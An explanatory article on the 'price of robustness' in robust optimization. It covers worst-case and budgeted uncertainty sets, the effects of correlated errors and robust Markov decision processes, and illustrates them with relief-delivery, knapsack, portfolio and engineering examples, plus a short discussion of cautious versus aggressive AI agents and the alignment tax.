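# The price of robustness: whether conservative objectives lose out to aggressive optimizers

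## What the price of robustness is

The price of robustness is the performance a decision-maker gives up by planning for the chance that their best-guess model of the world is wrong, when that model turns out to be right. The idea comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up across a range of possible data. Allen Soyster published the earliest work of this kind in 1973, the field grew rapidly from the late 1990s, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim coined the term "price of robustness" in 2004. Planners now use robust methods for supply chains, timetables, investment portfolios and chemical plants. The price matters in artificial intelligence because an AI agent that plans cautiously may have to compete with agents that do not.

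Suppose a relief agency has to send supplies to a town served by a highway and a longer hill road. Forecasters expect the highway to stay open. If they are right, sending every truck down the highway delivers 100 loads a day, while splitting the trucks between the two roads delivers 94. If the river floods the highway, the all-highway plan delivers 40 loads a day and the split plan delivers 80.

| Plan | Highway open (the forecast) | Highway flooded |
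|---|---|---|
| All trucks on the highway | 100 | 40 |
| Trucks split between the roads | 94 | 80 |

The middle column shows each plan's nominal result. A plan's worst-case result is the lower of its two numbers, which is 40 for the highway plan and 80 for the split plan. Splitting the trucks means 6 fewer loads on each dry day and 40 more on each flooded day.

### Definitions

The nominal model is the single best-guess description of the world that an ordinary optimizer treats as true. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (Goerigk and Schöbel, 2015) gives the most likely forecast and a measuring instrument's reading as typical cases. The uncertainty set, written U, is the collection of models or data values that a robust decision must hold up against. Whoever builds the model chooses this set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015)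 lists as a basic assumption of the method that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data fall inside the set. The relief agency's set has two members, highway open and highway flooded. It doesn't include a landslide on the hill road, so the split plan carries no guarantee against one.

Write x for the decision, u for the state of the world and f(x, u) for the result, with higher numbers better. An ordinary optimizer picks the decision x_nom that maximizes f(x, u_nom), where u_nom is the nominal model. A robust objective is an instruction to maximize the worst result over the uncertainty set, and it picks the decision x_rob that solves

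max over x of [ min over u in U of f(x, u) ].

This expression contains no probabilities. That is the main difference from stochastic optimization, which requires a distribution over outcomes. A robust plan must also satisfy any constraints, such as the load a bridge must bear, for every u in the set.

The price of robustness is then

[ f(x_nom, u_nom) − f(x_rob, u_nom) ] / f(x_nom, u_nom),

which for the trucks is (100 − 94)/100, or 6%. (When f is a cost, the sign flips.) The matching gain compares the two decisions in their own worst cases: [ min f(x_rob, u) − min f(x_nom, u) ] / min f(x_nom, u), with both minimums over U. For the trucks that is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%. Neither figure can be negative, since x_nom is by definition the best decision under the nominal model and x_rob the best in the worst case.

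Part of the measured price of robustness can be waste. If the agency's set included a third state in which both roads wash out and nothing arrives, every plan would have a worst case of zero. The robust objective would then rank all plans equally, even leaving the trucks in the depot. Gorissen and colleagues report that Iancu and Trichakis found this fault in the classical method, where considering only the worst case can lead to a decision that is needlessly poor in every milder case.

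The price of robustness also means little unless the gain is reported with it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remark that critics call worst-case methods too conservative in a literature that mostly does not measure the robustness gained. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with placing military assets at bases that an enemy may attack, reports both. With a wide uncertainty set, the worst-case score rises 18.3%, from 0.261 to 0.309, and placement quality falls by 10.7%. The two percentages are on different scales, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. A middle setting raises the worst-case score to only 0.271, which is about a fifth of the gain for about a fifth of the price (2.1%). The paper incorrectly describes this setting as capturing most of the gain.

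In the three test problems of *Robust fractional programming* (2015), whose objectives are ratios, the robust solution gave no significant improvement over the nominal one, even when comparing worst cases. One of those problems traded off the mean and variance of a return. Its nominal objective already rewarded low variance, so it included part of the robust objective.

### A different number under the same name

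Much of the literature uses "the price of robustness" for a different quantity. Goerigk and Schöbel give the usual definition as the robust plan's worst-case value divided by the nominal plan's nominal value. In the truck example, those values are 80 and 100, which suggests a price of 20%, more than three times the 6% above.

The agency gives up 6 of the 20 missing loads by splitting its trucks. The other 14 are lost to a flood even when the fleet is split. Gotoh and colleagues generalize this division to problems where the nominal model is a probability distribution and f is a cost. For any decision, the worst-case expected cost equals the expected cost under the nominal model plus an "ambiguity cost", which is zero when the set contains only the nominal model and grows as the set grows. A measure that combines the two losses will therefore tend to rise when someone widens the uncertainty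 set, even if the plan stays the same.

The two measures agree when the uncertainty affects only the constraints. If a bridge designer is unsure about traffic but knows the price of steel, a given design costs the same in every scenario, so f(x_rob, u) does not vary with u. Gorissen and colleagues accept the worst-case measure in that situation but discourage it when the objective is uncertain, because it then compares a nominal plan in good conditions with a robust plan in bad ones.

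*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert et al., 2025) defines the price of robustness as the robust solution's loss in the nominal scenario, and applies this definition to a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The column's load, the feed composition and a thermodynamic factor are all uncertain, which gives 28 scenarios. At the expensive end of the designs, the robust column has a normalized operating cost of 0.945 in its worst case and 0.902 in the nominal scenario. A column designed only for the nominal scenario can do no better than 0.902, so the price of robustness is zero. Dividing the worst case by the nominal optimum would instead give a surcharge of nearly 5%, which no operator pays under nominal conditions. For cheaper columns the price is positive, because adjusting the controls cannot fully make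 up for the cautious design. The cheapest column that works in all 28 scenarios also costs about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal one.

### Realized performance

A planner calculates nominal and worst-case results in advance, but the agency actually gets f(x, u) at whichever u occurs. A positive price of robustness does not determine which plan will do better in practice. If the highway floods with probability p, the highway plan averages 100 − 60p loads and the split plan 94 − 14p. Splitting delivers more on average once p exceeds 6/46, or about 13%. In a dry valley where the highway floods one day in fifty, splitting loses the agency an average of about 5 loads a day. Where it floods one day in five, splitting gains about 3. The robust objective recommends splitting in both places because it does not take p into account.

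Goerigk and Schöbel make the same complaint about the price in general. They call it a pessimistic view of robustness because nominal conditions may not occur, and the robust plan may end up saving money. How often this happens is less clear. Gotoh and colleagues summarize earlier work on decisions fitted to past data and then applied to new data. They conclude that the robust decision can have the lower expected cost, but that this is not guaranteed and any advantage is likely to be small.

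There is also a mathematical reason to expect an aggressive optimizer (an agent that maximizes its nominal objective with no allowance for error) to do fairly well with a model that is only roughly right. Gancarova and Todd (2011) show in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result* that an optimizer that maximizes a slightly wrong linear objective loses, on average, (1 − cos α)/2 of the true objective's full range, where α is the angle between the two objectives. This holds for any closed and bounded region of permitted plans. The average loss is under 1% at 10 degrees and just under 7% at 30 degrees. Since small errors of this sort cause little loss on average, protecting against them gains little on average too.

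But that result assumes the optimizer knows exactly which plans are possible. The optimum tends to lie right at the constraints, so a small error in them can make it infeasible. In a teaching example from *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, a drug maker's best plan on paper is to buy 438 kg of one raw material and produce 17,552 packs, for a profit of $8,820. The plan uses all the active agent that the raw material is assumed to yield, so if the yield is slightly lower, the company cannot make that many packs. The distillation columns had the same weakness. Schwientek and colleagues tested five designs that were optimal for the nominal scenario, letting the operating controls adapt to each of the 28 scenarios. Each design kept to its planned costs without breaking a constraint in only 11 to 13 scenarios.

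*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) raises a further limit of averages in connection with disaster relief. An expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble many times, but a planner sees only a few large disasters, and one bad outcome can determine the planner's whole record. An agency that would not survive a single failed delivery has reason to split its trucks even when p is well below 13%.

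### Three kinds of conservative agent

People call an agent conservative for several reasons, and the robust objective captures only one of them. Three dispatchers at the relief agency show the difference.

One splits the trucks. This is hedging against model error: it costs something when the forecast holds and pays when the forecast fails.

Another dispatcher optimizes less hard, stopping at the first plan that delivers at least 90 loads. The same formula gives the loss under the nominal model, with the chosen plan in place of x_rob, but accepting that loss may not improve the worst case. The plan might send every truck down the highway and do as badly in a flood as the aggressive plan. The argument for optimizing less hard is that the most extreme plans are often the ones that exploit a mistake in the objective, but this doesn't guarantee that a less extreme plan will avoid the mistake.

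The last dispatcher declines a profitable but harmful act by refusing to commandeer the town's ambulances, which would add 5 loads a day. Better modelling would reduce the hedger's loss, but this dispatcher gives up the 5 loads however good the forecast is. The benefit goes to patients, who do not appear in the agency's delivery figures.

These traits can even conflict. A worst-case planner with no other scruples may well seize every vehicle in the district, because doing so is excellent insurance against a flood. Evidence about one trait therefore does not carry over to another. If traders who hedge against model error survive in a market, that is no reason to think that traders who refuse to cheat their customers will also survive.

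A developer's spending on safety is part of a company's budget, whereas hedging, easing off and refusing harm are part of how an agent chooses. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making an AI system safe. A company can spend heavily on testing and monitoring an agent that is still an aggressive optimizer, and it can sometimes make an agent more restrained with a cheap change to its instructions.

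### What decides whether caution is affordable

Anyone who wants cautious agents to last still needs to find out how large the price of robustness is, whether it makes those agents lose out to competitors, and how to reduce it.

The price of robustness depends on the problem as much as on the method. Kilb and colleagues planned truck deliveries in the Philippines using data from Typhoon Noru in 2022. Their ordinary plan sent most trucks along one central corridor. The robust plan cut traffic there from 109 trucks to 38 and the load on the busiest road link from 31 to 22. It delivered more slowly at first, but both plans completed about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. The gain here is reduced crowding, which is a proxy for the deliveries that a washed-out road would prevent. The price was low because the network had other routes of nearly the same length. Kilb and colleagues note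 that it is high where the only alternative is a long detour. The price also depends on how much protection the planner demands. Soyster's full protection assumes that every uncertain quantity is at its worst at once, while a protection budget limits how many may go wrong together.

It is harder to say whether robust planners lose out to competitors, because competition depends on realized results. A 6% handicap on dry days might put an agency out of business if the fastest deliverer wins every contract, but it might be harmless if floods regularly ruin the agencies that never split their trucks. Financial economists study a version of this question as market selection, the process by which some traders' share of wealth shrinks to nothing while others' does not.

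Both engineering cases above suggest ways to lower the price of robustness. The distillation column could be robust at no nominal cost when its operators were free to adjust the controls after seeing the conditions, and the relief trucks could spread out at little cost because spare roads already existed.

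## How a protection budget sets the price in robust optimization

One of the relief agency's trucks can carry 5,000 kg. The depot holds crates labelled 50 kg, and any crate may weigh up to 5 kg more or less than its label. A loader who trusts the labels puts on 100 crates, while one who assumes that every crate is 5 kg overweight puts on 90, so the price of robustness is 10%. But if the errors are independent, most will cancel. A loader who counts on this, and reserves just enough capacity to keep the chance of overloading below 1%, can put on 97 crates, which lowers the price to 3%.

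Robust optimization started in 1973 with the rule that gives 90 crates. A rule that gives 97 and runs on ordinary linear-programming software came about thirty years later.

### Every coefficient at its worst

The truck's weight limit is a linear constraint,

a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + … + a_nx_n ≤ b,

where x_j is the amount of item j in the plan, the coefficient a_j is what one unit of that item uses up, and b is what is available. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear objective under constraints of this kind. Suppose the planner knows each coefficient only to within a margin, so that a_j lies somewhere between ā_j − â_j and ā_j + â_j. The nominal value is ā_j and the margin is â_j.

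Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, gave each activity a convex set K_j of possible resource demands. A plan is allowed only if x_1K_1 + … + x_nK_n fits entirely inside the set of available resources. When the sets are intervals, the condition comes down to

Σ ā_jx_j + Σ â_j|x_j| ≤ b.

The first sum is the nominal use of the resource. The second is a reserve large enough to cover every coefficient taking its worst value at once. The robust problem is still a linear program, and its solution is guaranteed to remain feasible as long as the data stay inside their intervals.

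The drawback is that the reserve grows in proportion to the number of uncertain items. If each crate is equally likely to be 5 kg over or 5 kg under, the loader who stops at 90 crates is guarding against all 90 being over, which has a probability of about one in 10^27. Few researchers took up Soyster's idea in the next two decades.

### How badly nominal plans fail

Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, mathematicians at the Technion in Israel, helped revive robust optimization in the late 1990s. Part of their case was evidence that ordinary optimization is more fragile than its users suppose. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), they examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. They treated a coefficient such as −8.598819 as uncertain, because it probably comes from a measurement or a forecast,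 and left simple fractions and the coefficients of equations unchanged. Then they perturbed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01%.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution now broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that the violation exceeded 100% in six of these and reached 210,000% in PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

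One PILOT4 constraint shows how tiny errors can do so much damage. It subtracts seven uncertain terms from one exact term and requires the difference to be at least 23.4. At the nominal optimum, the exact term is about 104,958 and the uncertain terms total about 104,935. The optimizer has pushed the difference down to exactly 23.4. Errors of 0.1% in the uncertain terms can add up to 105, about 450% of the required difference. Even when the errors were random and independent, at up to 0.1% each, Ben-Tal and colleagues found a 50% chance of some violation and an 18% chance of one larger than 150% of the required difference.

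The nominal optimum was fragile, but robust solutions did almost as well. At an error level of 0.1%, they lost less than 1% of the objective in every one of the NETLIB problems.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, found an even lower price when designing a cantilever arm from thin elastic bars. They measured how far each design gives way under load, setting the nominal design's figure under its intended load at 1. A stray load of 1% of the intended size could raise that figure to 17. The robust design's figure was 1.002 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under any load in its uncertainty set, so the price was about a quarter of one percent.

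Their antenna example gave a very different result. An array of 40 rings has to be sensitive in one band of directions and as insensitive as possible in the others, and the designer chooses a weight for each ring. No workshop can set the weights exactly. The table gives the strongest unwanted response for each of three designs, with ranges from 100 simulated antennas.

| Design | Weights exact | Weights off by up to 2% |
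|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

By the formula in the previous section, the price of robustness is about 260% for the ellipsoidal design and 510% for the interval design. These figures are correct but not very informative, because they compare a working antenna with one that nobody can build. Even errors of 0.1% push the nominal design's unwanted response above 97. A high price of robustness can therefore simply mean that the nominal result could not be achieved in practice.

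### Ellipsoids

The interval design in the table uses Soyster's reserve. The ellipsoidal design uses a smaller one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski objected that random errors are very unlikely to take their most damaging values all together, so they set the reserve by the standard deviation of the total error. If the errors are independent and s_j is the standard deviation of coefficient j, the constraint becomes

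Σ ā_jx_j + Ω √(Σ s_j²x_j²) ≤ b,

where the planner chooses the safety parameter Ω. This is the same as demanding that the constraint hold for every set of coefficients in an ellipsoid around the nominal values, which leaves out the corners where everything goes wrong at once. For normally distributed errors the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), so Ω = 5.24 keeps it near one in a million.

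With n equal exposures, the ellipsoidal reserve is smaller than Soyster's because it grows like √n rather than n. In the antenna, the smaller reserve lowered the unwanted response by about 40%. Both designs allowed for errors of only 0.1% in the weights. When the errors were 2%, twenty times larger than planned, the ellipsoidal design broke its constraints slightly, by up to 0.009, and the interval design did not break them.

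Ellipsoids add to the computation. They turn the robust version of a linear program into a conic quadratic program, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. Solvers handle such programs well when the decisions are continuous. When some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many crates to load, Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025) note in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* that nonlinear sets make the problem more demanding for commercial software than a linear formulation.

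### The budgeted constraint

Bertsimas and Sim wanted the smaller reserve while keeping the linear program. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), they used a protection budget Γ, a number between 0 and n. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, describe the set as the values an adversary can reach. Each coefficient stays at its starting value unless the adversary attacks it, and the adversary can make up to Γ attacks. Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem and Γ = n gives Soyster's. Γ doesn't have to be a whole number. With Γ = 2.5, two coefficients can reach their worst values and a third can go halfway.

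For a fixed plan x, the reserve has to cover the most damaging attack:

β(x, Γ) = max Σ â_j|x_j| z_j, subject to Σ z_j ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ z_j ≤ 1.

Here z_j is the fraction of its margin by which coefficient j deviates, and â_j|x_j| is the plan's exposure to that coefficient. The adversary attacks the largest exposures first, so when Γ is a whole number, the reserve is the sum of the Γ largest exposures.

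That is easy to compute once x is known, but the planner is still looking for x, and which exposures are largest depends on the answer. The constraint also has a maximization inside it, which linear-programming software can't accept. Linear-programming duality removes it. The dual of the adversary's problem is

min Γρ + Σ π_j, subject to ρ + π_j ≥ â_j|x_j|, ρ ≥ 0 and π_j ≥ 0.

Any ρ and π_j that satisfy these conditions give an upper limit on the damage, because

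Σ â_j|x_j| z_j ≤ Σ (ρ + π_j) z_j ≤ Γρ + Σ π_j.

The last step uses the adversary's own limits, Σ z_j ≤ Γ and z_j ≤ 1. Strong duality adds that the lowest such limit equals β(x, Γ) exactly. As Gorissen and colleagues explain, the planner can then drop the word "min". The constraint needs the reserve to be sufficient, and if any permitted ρ and π_j make it fit under b, the true worst case fits as well. The complete robust constraint is

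Σ ā_jx_j + Γρ + Σ π_j ≤ b,

ρ + π_j ≥ â_jy_j, −y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j, ρ ≥ 0, π_j ≥ 0,

where the extra variables y_j stand in for the absolute values. Everything in it is linear. The variable ρ also has a practical meaning, since it is the extra reserve that one more unit of Γ would require. On a truck of identical crates, ρ is 5 kg and every π_j is zero, so the reserve is 5Γ kg.

The method adds little computation. *Exact Solution of the Robust Knapsack Problem*, by Monaci, Pferschy and Serafini, applies it to the problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. With n items, the robust version has n + 1 additional continuous variables and n additional constraints. The paper also compares specialized algorithms that find exact solutions with up to 5,000 items. One approach solves the ordinary knapsack problem about n times with altered weights and keeps the best answer.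 For problems with yes-or-no decisions and uncertain costs, Fairbrother and colleagues point out that the budgeted robust version can be solved efficiently whenever the nominal problem can, but an uncertainty set that merely lists past scenarios makes even simple problems of this type hard.

### Why the budget grows with the square root of n

A plan that satisfies the budgeted constraint is guaranteed to stay feasible, regardless of probabilities, as long as no more than Γ coefficients are wrong. Bertsimas and Sim also proved a bound on the probability of a violation when more than Γ are wrong.

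Write η_j for the error in coefficient j as a fraction of its margin, so that η_j lies between −1 and 1. Bertsimas and Sim show that the plan can break the real constraint only if a weighted sum Σ γ_jη_j reaches Γ. The weights γ_j lie between 0 and 1. The largest exposures get a weight of 1 and the others proportionally less. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality gives

P(Σ γ_jη_j ≥ Γ) ≤ E[exp(θ Σ γ_jη_j)] / exp(θΓ).

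If the errors are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n separate expectations. If each error is also symmetric around zero, each of those is at most exp(θ²/2). The whole right-hand side is then at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), which is lowest at θ = Γ/n, where it equals

exp(−Γ²/2n).

The bound depends only on the ratio Γ²/n, so a planner with four times as many uncertain coefficients needs only twice the budget for the same level of safety. To hold the chance of violation to 1%, Γ has to be about 3.03√n. For 97 crates, Γ is 29.9, which means a reserve of 149 kg. At 50 kg per crate, the load plus the reserve comes to 4,999 kg, just under the truck's limit.

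Independent errors tend to partly cancel when added, as they do in an average. The total of n independent errors, each between −1 and 1, has a standard deviation of at most √n, while the worst total is n. As n grows, the worst total gets further from any likely total.

Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound from the probability that heads outnumber tails by at least the budget Γ in n fair coin tosses. This bound is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the budget that each bound requires for a violation probability of 1%.

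| Uncertain coefficients, n | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from the sharper bound | Sharper Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With 200 uncertain coefficients, a sixth of full protection is enough to keep the chance of violating the constraint within 1%. With five, full protection is necessary, because five fair coins all come up heads one time in 32, which is more than 1%. Partial protection can meet the 1% limit only when there are at least seven uncertain coefficients.

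The bound applies to one constraint at a time, so a plan with 400 constraints, each with a 1% chance of failing, may well fail somewhere. To get the overall chance down to 1%, the planner can hold each constraint's chance of failing to 0.0025%. Under the exponential bound, this raises every Γ by only about 50%, because the chance of failure falls steeply as Γ rises.

### Three experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a knapsack problem with 200 items and a capacity of 4,000. Item weights ranged from 20 to 29, and each could be off by up to 10%. The best selection was worth 5,592 with no protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of Γ = 36.8, the selection was worth 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the sharper bound put the chance of exceeding the capacity at no more than 0.57%. Full protection would remove that remaining risk but increase the loss by about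 four percentage points.

This case is nearly ideal for the method because it has many items, none of them matters much by itself, and the errors are independent by assumption.

The portfolio experiment has 150 assets, with expected returns that rise from 15% to 20% and risks that rise with them. Each asset's return can land above or below its expected value by a known margin, so the robust objective is to maximize the portfolio's return after the Γ most damaging shortfalls. A return of 1.200 in the table means each dollar becomes $1.20 on average.

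| Γ | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 1.184 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 1.168 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 0.024 |

With a protection budget of Γ = 0, the optimizer puts all the money into the asset with the highest expected return, which is also the riskiest. Raising the budget to 5 lowers the expected return by 1.6 cents per dollar and the standard deviation by more than 90%. Raising it to 20 lowers the expected return by another 1.6 cents and halves the remaining standard deviation. Raising it to 45 nearly doubles the standard deviation, which returns almost exactly to its level at Γ = 5, while the expected return is 3.4 cents lower than at Γ = 5.

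The reversal occurs because diversification does not improve the worst case under a very cautious budget. Under full protection, the worst case for a mix of assets is the average of their individual worst cases, so no mix can beat the single asset with the best worst case. In this model, that is the least risky of the 150 assets, with an expected return of 1.150 and a margin of 0.024. The optimal portfolio switches to it at a budget of about 40, so Γ = 45 already produces the fully protected portfolio, although it may look moderate next to 150 assets.

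PILOT4, the fragile NETLIB problem, is the least favourable of the three. Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2% in its uncertain coefficients and found that nearly any useful level of protection worsens the objective by about 7%, with little difference between a moderate guarantee and a nearly certain one. The earlier finding that robustness worsens the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem was for errors one-twentieth the size.

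The price hardly responds to Γ because each row has few uncertain coefficients, so their errors have little chance to cancel. The constraint that subtracts about 104,935 from 104,958 has 27 uncertain coefficients, but only seven multiply a nonzero variable at the nominal optimum, and one of those seven terms accounts for half the total. Errors in this row therefore cancel about as much as they would in a row with about three equal terms.

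### When the errors share a cause

The discount in all these examples depends on the step in the proof where the expectation splits into a product. That step needs independence. *The Price of Robustness* includes a model in which it fails, where a few underlying sources move many coefficients together:

a_j = ā_j + Σ_k η_k g_kj.

Each source k has an independent error η_k between −1 and 1, and g_kj measures how strongly that source moves coefficient j. The plan's exposure to source k is |Σ_j g_kjx_j|. The budget now limits how many sources may go wrong, and the n in the bound becomes the number of sources.

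Suppose the depot weighed every crate on the same scale, which may be off by up to 10% in either direction. The 97 crates on the truck then share one source of error, so n = 1. Even Γ = 1 gives an exponential bound of only 61%, and the only real protection is to reserve the full 5 kg for every crate, which brings the safe load back down to 90 crates. If the loader puts on 97 and the scale reads as low as it can, the truck is 335 kg overweight.

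The guarantee also requires the errors to average zero, a condition that *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) lists alongside independence. The total effect of a shared bias grows in proportion to n, while the reserve grows only with √n, so a bias far below the error limit can still do harm. On the truck, a scale that reads a little over 3% low uses up the whole reserve, and the truck is then overloaded about half the time even if the remaining errors are independent.

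Partial dependence also increases the protection needed, even at a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to miss in most data sets. If 200 errors have that correlation with one another, the variance of their total is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times what it would be under independence. The errors then cancel about as much as those of ten independent coefficients. According to the table above, ten coefficients need about 80% of full protection, while 200 need 17%.

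Goldberg and colleagues reproduce a bound that does without independence. For errors scaled to a variance of 1, the chance of violating a robust constraint is at most

1 / (1 + R²/λ_max),

where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the uncertainty set and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the errors' correlation matrix. The eigenvalue measures how much of the uncertainty lies in a single common direction. It equals 1 when the errors are uncorrelated and n when they all move as one. Take 200 errors and a set with R = 10. The bound is about 1% with no correlation, 17% with a correlation of 0.1, and 67% if there is a single common error. To get back to 1% in that last case, the planner has to enlarge the radius by a factor of √200, and this cancels the saving that the square root gave in the first place.

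A common cause doesn't always lead to a high price of robustness. The exposure |Σ_j g_kjx_j| adds the items' responses before taking the absolute value, so responses in opposite directions offset each other. For example, a company that both sells and burns oil has some protection against a wrong forecast of the oil price. The truck has no such offset because every crate adds weight.

The sets that Goldberg and colleagues propose help the same sort of plan. They limit how much neighbouring values can differ, such as the delays on adjoining stretches of road or the wind at nearby turbines. A plan that depends on those differences benefits because the sets exclude scenarios in which neighbouring values differ sharply. If every exposure has the same sign and the margins are equal, the set still includes the scenario with every value at its limit, so the reserve is the same as Soyster's.

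Investors face the problem on a larger scale. Gorissen and colleagues mention a model by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French that explains the returns of many assets with three economic factors. If those factors alone drove returns, a portfolio of 150 assets would have only three sources of error, too few to set the protection budget below its maximum at the 1% level.

With Bertsimas and Sim's parameters, if all 150 assets landed at the bottom of their ranges together, a dollar invested in each of their four portfolios would become $0.91 at Γ = 0, $0.95 at Γ = 5, $1.01 at Γ = 20 and $1.13 at Γ = 45. The Γ = 45 portfolio, which looked wasteful when errors were independent, would do best in such a crash. Whether Γ = 45 is excessive therefore depends on how the errors are related, which the budget doesn't account for.

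### Choosing the budget when the model may be wrong

Textbook examples usually take the intervals and Γ as known. Fairbrother and colleagues observe that, more than twenty years after the method appeared, there is still little principled guidance on how to construct them from data. They propose fitting a budgeted set around past observations so that the resulting plan's worst cost over those observations is within a known factor of the lowest achievable. In their two-dimensional illustration the factor is 1.56, so the plan's worst cost could be up to 56% higher than the lowest achievable.

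The construction relies on the geometry of the data and doesn't assume independence. If the data include a day on which every cost rose together, a small Γ fits badly and the guarantee gets worse, so the planner can see the problem. The planner gets no such warning if that kind of day hasn't happened yet.

A probability of violation, like an expected value, is a weaker guide for a decision made only once. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept such guarantees for call centres and email systems but are sceptical of them for PILOT4. Its true coefficients are fixed numbers that the modeller does not know, and there is no obvious distribution to draw them from. A budget still makes sense there as a count of how many coefficients may be wrong, but the planner loses the probabilistic argument that a small count is enough.

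This matters most for a planner who suspects that the whole model is wrong, because a single mistake then affects every coefficient. The planner may have estimated all of them from the same unrepresentative data, or used a method with a consistent bias. In that case, setting Γ at three times √n gives no assurance, however large n is. The relevant price is that of full protection, which is 10% instead of 3% on the truck, and 5.5% instead of 1.5% on the knapsack. Low figures for the price of robustness, including the best-known ones, mostly measure how much a planner gives up to protect against many small, unrelated errors.

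Engineers have long accepted more conservative designs where they distrust their models. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a railroad bridge. Its designers don't expect the errors in their model to cancel out, so they typically make bars and other safety-related parts 30 to 50% stronger than the calculations require.

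## The price in sequential decisions and reinforcement learning

An agent that acts every day makes a long series of choices, whereas a bridge designer commits to one design. Each result changes what the agent can do next. If the relief agency loses its only truck on Monday, it delivers nothing on Tuesday. A small error in estimating a daily risk then affects every later day, so hedging can be more valuable than in a one-off decision, but it can also sacrifice more performance.

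The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, such as "truck working" or "truck lost". It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state. To compare policies, planners add up the rewards after multiplying each reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

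In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. The robust objective is to find the policy with the highest worst-case total reward over that set.

### The robust Bellman equation

Write V(s) for the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. If the agent knows the transition probabilities P, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

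V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The value of a state is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, for the best available action. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the robust version:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

After the agent picks an action, an imaginary adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from the set U(s, a). A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 passes reduce it a hundredfold. The minimum inside the brackets is over all the distributions in the set, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness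 in Reinforcement Learning*, show how duality reduces it to a search over a single number for two common kinds of set.

Suppose the agency has one truck and a choice of two roads. On the mountain road, the truck delivers 1 load a day, with a 1% daily risk of a landslide that destroys it and ends deliveries for good. On the valley road, it delivers 0.4 loads a day with no risk. The agency's geologists think the landslide risk could be as high as 2%.

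Under the nominal model, the value V of always taking the mountain road satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 50.25. If the risk is 2%, the second 0.99 becomes 0.98 and V drops to 33.56. The valley road is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40 in either case.

| Policy | Landslide risk 1% (nominal) | Landslide risk 2% (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 50.25 | 33.56 |
| Valley road | 40 | 40 |

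The robust agent takes the valley road. The price of robustness is (50.25 − 40)/50.25, or about 20%, and the worst case improves by 19%.

The price of robustness depends on the geologists' upper limit for the landslide risk. The two roads are equally good at a risk of about 1.5%. With an upper limit below that, the robust agent takes the mountain road and the price is zero, but just above it the agent switches roads and the price jumps to 20%. The price also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the agent looks only about ten days ahead, and doubling the landslide risk lowers the value of the mountain road by 8% instead of 33%. The robust agent would then stay on the mountain road, and the price would again be zero.

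### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the true worst case only if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Researchers call such an uncertainty set rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The adversary can also make a new choice each time the agent returns to a state.

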